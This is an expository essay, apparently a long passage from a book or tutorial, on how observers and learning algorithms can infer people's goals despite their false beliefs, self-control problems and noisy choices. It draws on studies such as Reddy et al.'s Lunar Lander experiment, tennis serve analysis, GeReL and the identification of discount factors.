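Suppose the pilot can fire the engine now or let the craft fall a little longer. Firing guarantees a safe landing but uses fuel worth 1. Waiting saves the fuel but leaves only a 0.25 chance of landing safely, which the pilot mistakenly believes is 0.95. The pilot values a safe landing at 4 and a crash at 0, so to the pilot firing is worth 4 − 1 = 3 and waiting is worth 0.95 × 4 = 3.8. Under softmax choice with the noise parameter set to 1, the pilot waits 69 per cent of the time.

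An observer who sees many of these decisions can work out that waiting is worth 0.8 more to the pilot than firing. If U is the value of a safe landing and p is the pilot's own estimate of the chance, then

pU − (U − 1) = 0.8, or U(1 − p) = 0.2

If an observer assumes that the pilot knows the real chance, 0.25, then U is about 0.27, and the observer concludes that the pilot hardly minds crashing. An observer who instead knows that a safe landing is worth 4 can work out that p is 0.95 and that the pilot has misjudged gravity. Without either number, the equation has infinitely many solutions. Researchers studying such beliefs have therefore looked for situations where they already know what the person wants.

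### Errands with known goals

At the drinks machine, the observer could ask the person to fetch a tea for someone else. If the person is willing to help, the observer knows their goal. If they then press the right-hand button, which gives coffee, the probability that they have the buttons mixed up rises from 0.10 to 0.68, using the same numbers as before. If the observer then asks for a coffee and the person presses the left-hand button, the probability rises to 0.98.

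Now the person presses the left button for a drink of their own. The probability that they want coffee is 0.93. Without the two errands, it would have been 0.14.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, apply the same idea to longer tasks. They first watch someone attempt tasks with known rewards and infer what the person believes each action will do (the person's *internal dynamics*). They then use these beliefs to interpret the person's actions when the goal is unknown.

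The method assumes that people choose well given their beliefs, apart from random error, and that those beliefs don't change. Reddy and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable for someone who has practised with a robot's controls but still finds them unintuitive. The method would not suit a beginner whose beliefs change with every mistake.

Programs usually learn dynamics from records of what happened after each action. Those records don't reveal what a person believed would happen, because an outcome such as a plane crash depends on how gravity works, whatever the pilot thought. The observer must use only the situations and the actions to infer what results the person expected.

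### From expected results to actions

The *soft Bellman equation* connects expected results to actions. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability that the person gives to reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. For a task with reward R,

Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

Here V(s) is the long-run value of being in state s for someone who makes softmax choices, and the probability of each action is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). So if we know the reward and guess the person's beliefs, we can predict how often they will take each action.

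Reddy and colleagues run this calculation backwards, in a method they call *inverse soft Q-learning*. It looks for the beliefs T that make the observed actions most likely. Instead of solving the equation exactly for every possible T, the program adjusts T and the Q values together and pays a penalty when they disagree. The disagreement for task i is

δᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′)]

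and the program minimises

−Σ log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δᵢ(s, a)²

The first sum covers the actions the person took, and grows when the Q values make those actions unlikely. The second covers all tasks, states and actions, and grows when the Q values do not follow from T. The constant ρ weights the second sum. If it were zero, the program could give a high value to whatever the person did, without finding any belief that would justify it.

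The tasks have different rewards, so each has its own Q values, but they all share one T. A flying game has too many states to check the equation at every one, so the program checks it only at a sample of states reached by random play.

### Why one task is not enough

Suppose the observer watches someone move around a grid using four keys, and the only task is to reach the top right-hand corner. Whichever key the person presses, the observer can explain the choice by assuming they expected that key to take them straight to the corner. This explanation fits everything the person does but is useless for predicting what they will do when the target moves.

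That explanation becomes harder to defend with more tasks. Suppose the person presses "left" whenever the target is directly above them, at any distance. One key cannot lead straight to all those targets, but the belief that "left" moves them one square up fits every press.

Reddy and colleagues also try a second remedy, an *action-intent prior*. It assumes that the person expects each action to do what some available action really does:

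T(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b T_real(s′ | s, b) f(b | s, a)

The function f gives the probability that someone who takes action a in state s means to do what action b really does. On a grid of 49 squares with four keys, an unrestricted T has 9,408 free probabilities, while f has 588. The prior rules out the belief that a key leads straight to a distant corner, but also some mistakes that people might make, such as thinking that a key moves them two squares.

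### Tests with simulated mistakes

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people, whose beliefs they could set. On a seven-by-seven grid, one simulated person mixed up the keys in the same way everywhere, and another mixed them up differently from place to place. The program was given 1,000 attempts at each training task to learn from.

The inferred beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. The consistent mistake was much easier to learn than the one that varied, because someone with a consistent misunderstanding reveals it in every square, whereas the program has to learn varying mistakes separately. The action-intent prior helped with the consistent mistake but had mixed effects on the varying one.

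Another test used the classic finding that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. The keys changed an object's acceleration, but the simulated person thought the keys set its velocity and that the object would stop as soon as they released the key. This person kept overshooting the target or going out of bounds. The program correctly inferred both parts of the false belief.

The next question was whether knowing someone's false beliefs helps an observer infer their goals. Someone who wants to reach the top of the grid, but doesn't know that their "up" key moves them down, will travel down. An observer who assumes that they know what the keys do will conclude that they want to be at the bottom. The two cases differ at the bottom edge, where someone who wanted to be there has no reason to keep pressing the key, while the mistaken person continues to press it.

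Reddy and colleagues compared three ways of inferring the reward when the keys were scrambled. They scored each by how much of the true reward a planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed correct beliefs, failed. The same algorithm recovered accurate rewards when it used beliefs learned from earlier tasks. A version of *simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics* (SERD), which infers both at once, did better than chance but much worse than the method that learned the beliefs first.

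The comparison was unequal, because the successful approach had already used tasks with known goals. That extra information seems to explain the difference in results. Reddy and colleagues note that their algorithm can in principle run without known rewards, but that in practice this usually makes the correct beliefs too difficult to learn.

### Landing a simulated spacecraft

To test whether real people make mistakes of this kind, Reddy and colleagues asked 12 people to play *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, which gave nine tasks with known goals. After a short practice, each person played 45 rounds with help from a program and 45 without, in an order that varied between people.

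Seven settings govern the game's physics, including engine power and game speed. Reddy and colleagues searched for the settings under which people's unassisted play would have made the most sense, and found that game speed mattered far more than the rest. People's play best matched a game slower than the real one. In a slower game the forces are weaker and the craft falls more gently, which fits the impression that players underestimated gravity.

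The helping program used this result to reinterpret each command. It calculated where the command would have taken the craft in the slower game, and took whichever action would bring the real craft closest to that state. This required no information about where the player was trying to land.

With help, people landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They also rated how much they agreed with statements about the game, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table gives some of the average ratings.

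| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I understood how to complete the task | 6.42 | 6.75 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

All of these changes were statistically significant except the one in the second row. People knew what they were supposed to do and mostly felt that the controls responded, but before the program helped, they felt that their actions didn't have the result they intended.

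This is indirect evidence about beliefs, because nobody measured what the players expected the craft to do, so Reddy and colleagues could not compare the inferred beliefs with the real ones. They argue that the help would not have worked so well if the inferred beliefs had been badly wrong.

But the help might also have worked for people with accurate beliefs and slow reactions. A player who knows exactly how strong gravity is but fires the engine too late will also look like someone playing a slower game. The program lowered the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which gives a slow player more time. With help, people went from 18 actions a minute to 84. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may instead know the real physics but use a simpler version because they find the real one too complicated to plan with.

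As with the drinks machine, information could help separate these explanations. Telling players how strongly gravity pulls should help those who underestimated it, but not those who react too slowly.

### Students, prosthetics and tennis

Other researchers have inferred beliefs from behaviour where the goal was known. Reddy and colleagues describe how Anna Rafferty and others, working on educational games, diagnosed students' misconceptions and used the diagnoses to give personalised hints. A student solving an equation is presumably trying to find the right answer, so a wrong step is evidence about what the student thinks the rules are.

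Suppose one student in ten believes that a number can move across the equals sign without changing its sign, and makes this mistake nine times in ten. Other students make it carelessly 2 per cent of the time. If a student turns x + 3 = 7 into x = 10, the probability that they hold the misconception rises from 0.10 to 0.83. A second such mistake raises it to 0.996. Repetition helps here because the observer knows the student's goal, whereas it could not reveal mixed-up buttons when the observer didn't know which drink the person wanted. However, Rafferty's method chooses from a fixed list of possible misconceptions, so a student with an unlisted one would get a hint meant for a different misconception.

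Golub and colleagues (2013) studied people's beliefs about devices controlled by brain signals. Their method also assumes the goal is known, and it accounts for the delay before the user senses what the device has done. It requires the dynamics and the reward to have simple mathematical forms, a restriction that Reddy and colleagues set out to remove.

In professional tennis, the goal is known outside the laboratory. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) assume in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a service game and 0 for losing it. The server can aim to the receiver's left or right, or at the body. The server needs to know how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely it is to win the point if it does.

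Anderson and colleagues estimated these chances from records of professional matches and calculated the best direction for each serve. Rafael Nadal was winning about 71 per cent of his service games against Novak Djokovic. The calculated strategy would have raised that to 91.5 per cent, as long as Djokovic did not notice and adapt. The gain is large because small advantages on each point add up over a game. A server who goes from winning 50 per cent of points to 55 per cent goes from winning 50 per cent of games to about 62 per cent.

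They then looked for the chances that would make the servers' actual choices sensible. Given these apparent beliefs, most servers were choosing almost as well as they could. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the poor choices came mainly from false beliefs about the players' strengths and weaknesses, rather than an inability to work out the best serve.

That conclusion also depends on how far ahead servers are assumed to plan. If Nadal was trying to win the whole game when he served to Roger Federer, his choices imply beliefs under which he would win only 64 per cent of his service games. If he was thinking about one point at a time, they imply 81 per cent, much closer to the 79 per cent he won. An observer who knew the reward but assumed the wrong planning horizon could therefore still mistake short-sighted planning for pessimism. The shorter horizon usually fitted the data better.

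The estimates also reflect more than belief, because Anderson and colleagues fitted them to the results of the serves as well as to their directions, which pulls them towards the real chances. Letting choices and outcomes vary freely across the 324 situations in their model of a service game would take 4,536 parameters for each pair of players, so they had to restrict the form the chances could take, and used 44. Rawat and Rust say the servers' beliefs could be identified because of these restrictions and the known reward.

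A reviewer raised the different objection that players may know things about their health or stamina that the records omit. A serve that looks like a mistake might then be a sensible response to a sore shoulder. Anderson and colleagues accept this limitation, but reply that players would still have won more games on average by following strategies based only on public information.

### When neither is known

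In most of life nobody hands the observer a known goal. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out the full problem with three unknowns: the person's reward, the person's beliefs about the dynamics, and the real dynamics. Leaving aside the starting state, the probability of a series of observations is

Π π(a | s; R, T_person) × T_real(s′ | s, a)

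The first factor covers what the person chose, which depends on the reward and their beliefs. The second covers what happened next, which depends only on the real world.

Herman and colleagues mainly wanted to learn from few observations. In their test, a simulated traveller crossed a map made from a satellite image. Moves succeeded 80 per cent of the time on open ground and 30 per cent in forest. A long detour around the forest suggests that it is hard to cross, even if the program has never seen anyone try. With few demonstrations, their method, SERD, learned the reward and the terrain more accurately than methods that estimated the terrain separately, and its advantage carried over to a second map.

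But in these experiments Herman and colleagues set the traveller's beliefs equal to the real dynamics, which made the detour informative about the forest. If a real traveller avoided an easy path because of an old rumour about wolves, the program could wrongly learn that the path was difficult. SERD's equations allow for false beliefs, but the experiments did not test whether SERD can find them.

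The difficulty of fitting both freely appears in inverse form in the pilot's equation, where a higher U can always go with a higher p. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same problem in larger models. A program can make an observed action look more attractive by raising the reward or by making the expected results better, and either change improves the fit. Without a further restriction, the program cannot distinguish a truly high reward from "falsely optimistic dynamics", so the paper adds a prior.

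*What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) also relies on priors, but infers goals from people's ratings of a robot rather than from their actions. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know this may give the robot a low rating for avoiding the living room. A program that doesn't allow for the owner's mistake will infer that the owner wants the robot in the living room, when the owner really wants clean floors.

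The GeReL method assumes that people imagine the best plan for the robot, given their own wants and beliefs, and rate its behaviour by how closely it matches that plan. Gong and Zhang tested their method on one simulated rater who believed the robot's up and down moves were reversed, and on another who confused all four directions. The table gives the distance between the inferred and true rewards, so lower numbers are better.

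| Method | Up and down reversed | All four confused |
|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| Version of SERD | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| GeReL, assuming correct beliefs | 26.7 | 24.0 |
| Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning | 23.3 | 28.0 |

The two methods that assumed correct beliefs did worst, and when up and down were reversed, their estimates moved towards the opposite of the true reward. GeReL recovered both the reward and the false belief fairly well without being given either.

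Gong and Zhang argue that this does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the theorem applies when the planner itself is unknown, whereas they fix how people turn wants and beliefs into ratings. They accept that several combinations of reward and belief can still fit the same ratings. They choose between these by assuming the answer has a certain form, so the method's success in one simulation does not guarantee that it would pick the right combination elsewhere.

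They also tested it on real people, who rated a robot that fetches coffee. In the rain, the robot can either use an umbrella and risk spilling the coffee, or get wet. Twelve people saw a robot on wheels and another 12 saw a humanoid. The humanoid was actually less likely to spill, but people expected it to spill more (3.58 on a five-point scale, against 2.92 for the robot on wheels). They also cared more about keeping the humanoid dry (3.67 against 2.83).

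GeReL inferred both differences in the right direction from the ratings. The version that assumed correct beliefs inferred that people cared more about keeping the wheeled robot dry. Gong and Zhang could check these inferences against people's own answers, which was impossible in the *Lunar Lander* study, because they had asked about beliefs and wants before the ratings began. But they had asked only one question about beliefs and one about wants, and each group had 12 people, so they could check only which group's average was higher, not whether GeReL was right about any particular person.

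## Time-inconsistent choices combined with false beliefs

People can misjudge what they will do, just as the pilot in the landing game misjudged what the craft would do. Someone might buy vegetables on Sunday, sure that they will cook on Thursday, and then order a pizza that night. They may like pizza better, they may have wrongly expected to be home early, or they may have wanted the vegetables until pizza was only half an hour away.

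In the last case the person is *time-inconsistent*. They abandoned the plan because the relative value of the two meals shifted as dinner approached, even though they learned nothing new between Sunday and Thursday.

A constant discount factor cannot produce such a shift. If every day of waiting multiplies a reward by γ, then choosing between 100 dollars today and 110 tomorrow means comparing 100 with 110γ. Delaying both payments by 30 days multiplies both values by γ³⁰, so the preference stays the same.

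*Hyperbolic discounting* gives a reward at delay d the weight 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply value falls. With k = 1 and the delay in days, 100 dollars now is worth 100 and 110 dollars tomorrow is worth 55, so someone who discounts this way takes the 100 dollars. But 110 dollars in 31 days is worth 110/32 = 3.44, and 100 dollars in 30 days is worth 100/31 = 3.23, so a month ahead they plan to wait for the larger sum. On day 30 the two options are again worth 100 and 55, and they take the 100 dollars.

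### Two ways to plan around temptation

Such a person's choices over several steps depend on whether they foresee the reversal. A *naive* person expects their future self to weigh things as they do now, while a *sophisticated* person correctly predicts what their future self will choose. Naivety is therefore a false belief about the person's own later choices rather than about the world.

Evans and colleagues write both kinds of planning with the same pair of equations:

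C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α EU(a; s, d))

EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(a′; s′, d + 1)]

C is the probability of choosing action a in state s, seen from a delay of d steps, and α is the softmax noise parameter. The second equation adds the discounted utility of the action to the expected value of what follows. Naive and sophisticated people differ only in how they imagine their next action, a′. The naive person draws it from C(s′, d + 1), as if the future self would also evaluate the choice from a delay, while the sophisticated person draws it from C(s′, 0), knowing that the future self will choose with no delay. When either of them acts, d is 0.

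Evans and colleagues illustrate this with Alice and Beth, who are looking for lunch in a small town with two branches of a donut shop and a vegetarian café. On a simplified map with made-up numbers, the nearer donut shop is five steps from the start and the other is six. The short route to the café passes the second donut shop and ends two steps beyond it. A longer route takes ten steps and passes neither shop. A donut is worth 10, lunch at the café is worth 24, and k is 1 per step. We ignore random error and the effort of walking.

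| Where Alice is | Donut at the second shop | Café by the short route |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/7 = 1.43 | 24/9 = 2.67 |
| One step before the shop | 10/2 = 5 | 24/4 = 6 |
| At the shop door | 10 | 24/3 = 8 |

Alice is naive. She sets off for the café by the short route but goes into the second donut shop on the way. This is a poor plan whichever she prefers, since someone who wanted a donut all along would have gone to the nearer shop. Beth, who is sophisticated, knows that the short route would end in a donut worth 1.43 to her now. The nearer donut shop is worth 10/6 = 1.67 and the long way to the café 24/11 = 2.18, so she takes the long way. If that road were closed, she would go to the nearer donut shop.

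### Inferring tastes, beliefs and self-control together

Evans and colleagues infer five unknowns from a person's walks alone: the person's beliefs about which places are open, the utility of each restaurant, the discount strength k, the noise parameter α, and a type, which is naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. They apply Bayes' rule to all five at once, as in the inverse planning of the food-truck studies. Each unknown has a uniform prior over a limited range, and their program evaluates a grid of combinations. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be pleasant at first and less so afterwards.

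From Alice's walk, the program infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a donut, since she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the shop. On the simplified map, with a donut worth 10, the following café values produce each walk.

| Discount strength k | Alice's walk | Beth's walk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13.3 to 15 | none |
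| 0.5 | 14.3 to 20 | 17.1 to 20 |
| 1 | 15 to 30 | 18.3 to 30 |
| 2 | 15.5 to 50 | 19.1 to 50 |

The stronger the discounting, the more the café can be worth without changing the walk. An observer who sees only these walks therefore cannot tell a strong love of the café and weak self-control from a milder love and somewhat better self-control. Evans and colleagues found the same trade-off for Beth, whose walk was most probable when the café's utility and the discount strength were in balance.

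A false belief could also explain Beth's long route. Suppose the route passes a noodle shop that is closed today, and the observer doesn't know whether Beth knew this. She might have set out for noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café, in which case she need not find donuts tempting at all. In the posterior, her belief about the shop and her taste for noodles depend on each other. If she was confident that the shop was open, her walk is most probable when she likes noodles a lot, but if she thought it was closed, her taste for noodles doesn't affect the probability of the walk.

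A helper would give one of these people directions that avoid donut shops and the other a list of opening hours. Telling Beth that the noodle shop has closed would help to distinguish them, because the person avoiding donuts would still go the long way next time.

Evans and colleagues also gave their program three lunch choices by one person, who ate donuts twice and went to the café once. The person took Beth's detour to the café, and one of the maps included a closed road. The program put the probability that this person preferred the café at 0.59, with a 95 per cent interval of ±0.05. When the program did not allow for time inconsistency, it inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the detour as noise.

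The 0.59 is a modest result. If the café and the donut shop began with equal odds, the three lunches multiplied the odds in favour of the café by only about 1.4. The figure also depends on the prior for noise, and rises as that prior makes very noisy choices less probable. But it shows that the option a person chooses most often is not always the one an observer should think they value most.

### Do people reason this way?

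In their first experiment, Evans and colleagues showed 120 people either Alice's walk or Beth's. The participants knew that the walker had accurate beliefs, and had seen two earlier lunches that suggested a preference for the café. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk. These ratings show that people recognise temptation once they have ruled out false beliefs and have evidence of the walker's tastes.

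In the second experiment, participants no longer saw earlier lunches, and the walker might be mistaken about what was open. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk in their own words and 40 explained Beth's, this time with the noodle shop closed. Explanations based on false beliefs or simple preferences were now more common than those based on temptation. One participant wrote of Alice's walk, "He did not know there was a closer location."

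The program ranked temptation lower too. As the table of café values shows, a naive Alice makes her walk only if the café's value falls within a narrow range. Someone who likes donuts best and thinks the nearer donut shop is closed makes the same walk under many more combinations of values. Bayes' rule therefore favours the false belief, even if the observer starts with no view about which mistake is more common. The program and the participants agreed on the top three explanations for each walk, but since there were only four categories, this means only that they agreed on which came last.

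In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches and said which restaurant the person preferred. Evans and colleagues report that 54 per cent chose the café, with a 95 per cent interval of 7 points either side, and count this as a majority agreeing with their program. The interval looks too narrow. For a yes-or-no answer from 50 people, 7 points is one standard error, and a 95 per cent interval is about 14 points either side (40 to 68 per cent). If all 50 had chosen by tossing a coin, at least 27 of them (54 per cent) would have picked the café about one time in three.

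So the majority may be due to chance. The result still counts against the idea that nearly everyone infers preference by counting choices, since most people would then have said donuts. But it could have come from 50 people reasoning about temptation or from 50 people guessing.

### Patience or preference

Economists have asked the more basic question of whether choices can reveal a person's discount factor at all. Suppose someone goes for a run on 73 per cent of days, so that running, like the commuter's bus, is worth about 1 more to them than the alternative. If a run brings a health benefit of 10 the next day and the discount factor is 0.9, the run itself must be worth 1 − 9 = −8. If the discount factor is 0.2, it must be worth 1 − 2 = −1. A patient person who hates running would therefore run as often as an impatient person who hardly minds it.

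The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that this is a general problem. For any discount factor at least 0 and below 1, some set of utilities reproduces all the choices exactly, and the set is unique once the observer fixes the utility of one reference option. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that researchers therefore often assume a plausible value, such as 0.95.

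The usual remedy is to find something that changes the future without changing the present. If a new scheme raises the next day's benefit from 10 to 12 and the run stays as unpleasant, the patient runner will run on 94 per cent of days and the impatient one on 80 per cent. Abbring and Daljord give an example from American health insurance. People paid 25 per cent of their drug costs until the year's total reached 2,510 dollars, and then paid the full price for a while. A drug's benefit is the same just below that threshold as far below it, so someone who cuts back before reaching it must be looking ahead.

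Magnac and Thesmar proved that a condition of this kind can pin down the discount factor, but their condition concerns a combination of present utility and later value, which is hard to check in practice. Abbring and Daljord studied the more natural condition that present utility alone stays the same. They found that it narrows the discount factor to a set of separate values, but not always to just one. In one of their examples, with three states and two actions, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same data. This is possible because a person who cares less about the future can respond to it just as strongly if it varies more.

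An observer can also compare several people. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, consider experts who want the same thing but look different distances ahead, such as doctors who differ in how soon they take patients off ventilators. If the observer knows two experts' discount factors, their choices can identify the shared reward up to a constant. If the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward fits, which reveals the error, or exactly one reward fits (again up to a constant) and may be false.

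Observing more experts helps. Yao and colleagues found that with more than two, usually only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward that fitted all the experts. This makes sense because each new expert adds one unknown discount factor but provides a whole policy as evidence. However, this relies on the experts sharing a goal. A doctor who removes the ventilator early may be focused on the next few days, or may worry more than colleagues do about the harm ventilators cause.

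### Present bias and putting things off

Economists often study time inconsistency with a simpler formula than the hyperbolic one. A reward now has weight 1 and a reward d periods away has weight βδᵈ, where δ is an ordinary discount factor and β, the *present-bias* factor, lowers the value of every reward that is not immediate. With β = 0.8 and δ = 1, a person prefers 100 dollars now to 110 tomorrow (100 against 88), but prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30 (88 against 80).

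Separating β from δ is harder than estimating ordinary discounting. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) shows that without extra assumptions, any pair of values fits any set of choices. Under two suitable conditions on utility, usually only a finite number of pairs fit, but with realistic amounts of data only the product βδ can be estimated precisely.

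Only the product of β and δ determines the weight a person gives the next period. Someone with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.9 gives it a weight of 0.72, and so does someone with β = 0.9 and δ = 0.8. Their weights differ only for later periods. A reward two periods away has a weight of 0.65 for the first person and 0.58 for the second. Abbring and colleagues also assume that people are sophisticated, and their method does not easily extend to people who misjudge their future choices.

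One suggestion is to look directly for preference reversals, as laboratory studies do. In a classic example, people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. This pattern is not conclusive, because someone who is hungry today and expects to be less hungry next year could make the same choices without any present bias.

Putting off a chore until the deadline is not good evidence of present bias, as Heidhues and Strack (2021) show in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*. The nuisance of a chore varies from day to day, so it can be sensible to wait for an easier day. Suppose someone must pay a fine today or tomorrow, and each day the hassle is equally likely to be 1 or 5, so tomorrow's hassle is 3 on average. A time-consistent person waits if today's hassle is above 3, and a present-biased person who weights tomorrow's hassle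 by β = 0.8 waits if it is above 2.4. Both therefore pay today if the hassle is 1 and wait if it is 5.

Heidhues and Strack prove a much stronger result, assuming that the hassle comes from the same unknown distribution every day and that the observer knows the exact probability of completing the task on each day, given that the person has not done it yet. These probabilities can only stay level or rise as the deadline approaches. For almost any such pattern, and any β and δ, some distribution of hassle reproduces it exactly, whether the person is sophisticated or (with δ below 1) fully naive. In one example, a time-consistent person and one with β = 0.8 have 30 days to pay a parking fine. Their chances of paying differ by less than half a percentage point each day, and both have about a 73 per cent chance of paying on the last day if they have waited that long.

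In practice, researchers choose a convenient payoff distribution, and that choice can determine the estimate of β. Heidhues and Strack simulated a time-consistent person who had five days to finish a task, with payoffs drawn from a uniform distribution. They then estimated β under different assumed distributions, with unlimited data and the correct mean, variance and δ.

| Assumed distribution of payoffs | Estimated β, naive | Estimated β, sophisticated |
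|---|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Every wrong assumption made a time-consistent person look present-biased. The logistic distribution corresponds to softmax choice between acting and waiting, so the standard assumption about random error can itself make people appear to have weak self-control. The normal distribution fitted almost perfectly, so the researcher could not have detected the error from the data.

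Extra deadlines do not seem to help much in identifying present bias. In *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting from Task-Completion Data*, Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023) simulated fines with penalties that rise after 20, 40 and 60 days. Once they adjusted the distribution of effort costs, simulated people with present bias (β = 0.8) behaved almost exactly like those without it. Forgetting, which limits ability rather than reflecting impatience, can leave patterns that nothing else in their model produces, but they doubt that real records would be good enough to show them.

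Heidhues and Strack found that it helps to know what people would pay to keep the option of doing the task later. But with five days of such data and δ correctly fixed at 1, any β from 0.82 to 1.28 fitted their time-consistent person. It took 20 days of data to narrow that range.

A person who pays to restrict their own future choices gives more direct evidence of time inconsistency, but not doing so is little evidence of time consistency. In Heidhues and Strack's setting, even a sophisticated person with strong present bias never wants an earlier deadline, because it would leave fewer days on which the task might be easy.

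### Which preference is the real one

Suppose the observer has worked everything out, including that Alice values the café at 24 and a donut at 10, with k = 1. It is still unclear what she wants for lunch. Evans and colleagues define a person's preferences as their utilities before discounting, which favours the café. This definition treats hyperbolic discounting as a fault in Alice's planner. An observer could instead make discounting part of her reward function, so that she wants things more when they are close. Both descriptions predict every step she takes, so choosing between them requires one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed an observer cannot avoid.

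There is a good case for the long-run preference. Alice prefers the café at every step until she reaches the shop door, and again afterwards if she regrets the donut. At the door, only the donut's distance has changed, and being closer doesn't make it taste better. Beth is willing to walk further so that her later self doesn't face the decision. A smoker who wants to quit would probably not want a friend to supply cigarettes on the grounds that each one was a real choice.

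But there are also reasons to respect the momentary preference. The person at the door is the one who will eat the lunch, and knows how hungry they are and how the donuts smell. It is easy to plan a healthy meal days ahead, when you don't yet have to eat it. Some long-run preferences may also be closer to what people think they ought to want than to what would please them. Alice favours the café at more points along the walk, but this is weak evidence that she should eat there, because she isn't eating at any of those points. A helper who always sided with the plan could justify overruling almost any present wish.

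Beth's detour shows what she wants at the start of the walk and that she expects to want something else later, but it doesn't show that her earlier preference is the right one.

False beliefs sometimes give a reason to favour one of two conflicting preferences. Alice may have set out for the café because she misjudged her own tastes, and discovered at the donut shop that she wanted a donut. Her momentary preference would then be the better informed one. The smoker's momentary preference may be the less informed one, if each cigarette depends on the false belief that one more will do no harm. An observer could test Alice by telling her at the start that she will want a donut when she reaches the shop. If she then takes the long way round, she regards the donut as a temptation. If she goes to the nearer donut shop, she may have accepted that she likes donuts better, but this is not conclusive,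 because someone who valued the café at 16 would also choose the donut shop, as the café would not be worth the longer walk.

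## Limited planning and attention

Someone goes out, lets the door lock behind them and then remembers that the keys are on the kitchen table. They didn't think far enough ahead, even though they knew where the keys were and how the lock works, and didn't want to be locked out. An observer who assumes that people think everything through would have to call this a random slip or conclude that the person wanted to be locked out.

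### One number for ability

The simplest measure of how well someone chooses is the noise parameter α in the softmax formula. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a reason for using it. If we know only a person's average shortfall from the best possible reward, the softmax formula describes their choices while assuming as little else as possible, and each shortfall corresponds to exactly one α. For the person at the drinks machine whose finger slips 5 per cent of the time, the shortfall is 0.05 and α is 2.94.

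But α enters the formula only through the product αQ. If we double every reward and halve α, the product stays the same, and so do the choice probabilities. Someone who presses the wrong button 27 per cent of the time might value the right drink at 1, as the first person does, and have an α of 1, or might value it at only 0.34 and have an α of 2.94. The observer can't tell whether this person is careless or doesn't want the drink much. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study how far softmax choices determine a person's rewards when α is given. If α is unknown, the choices don't determine the overall size of the rewards.

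This is often harmless, because doubling every reward leaves the best plan unchanged. It causes problems when a helper has to decide which of two people needs a drink more, or when one person's α changes. Someone who presses the wrong button 5 per cent of the time in the morning and 27 per cent at night is probably tired, but an observer who assumes a constant α would conclude that drinks matter to them only a third as much at night.

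In simulations, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating α harms the inferred rewards more than underestimating it. For example, if α is 2.94, a wrong press has a probability of 0.05. An observer who assumes that α is 6 gives it a probability of 0.0025, and so treats one slip as strong evidence that the person wanted the other drink.

If the observer knows α, the person's mistakes help show how strong their preferences are. A person who never errs presses the tea button every time, whether they slightly prefer tea or can't stand coffee. If they sometimes press the coffee button by mistake, the observer can infer the strength of the preference from how often they do so. *Human irrationality* (2021) constructs a case in which an observer can learn nothing about the person's rewards from perfect choices but everything from softmax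 choices.

### Errors that repeat

Softmax choice also treats each error as independent of earlier ones. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a person who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the best, but the person takes A four days in a row. An observer who knows the rewards and assumes softmax choice still confidently predicts B on the fifth day.

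Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that people choose a whole policy rather than each action separately, with better policies exponentially more likely:

P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward of the policy π, and β plays the role of α. A person who has settled on route A will probably take it again tomorrow.

Habit changes what an observer should infer from repeated behaviour when the rewards are unknown. Suppose people take their favourite route with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1, and an observer sees someone take route A on four walks. If each walk was a separate choice, the evidence favours "likes A best" over "likes B best" by 8⁴, or 4,096 to 1. If the person chose once and then followed a habit, the odds are only 8 to 1.

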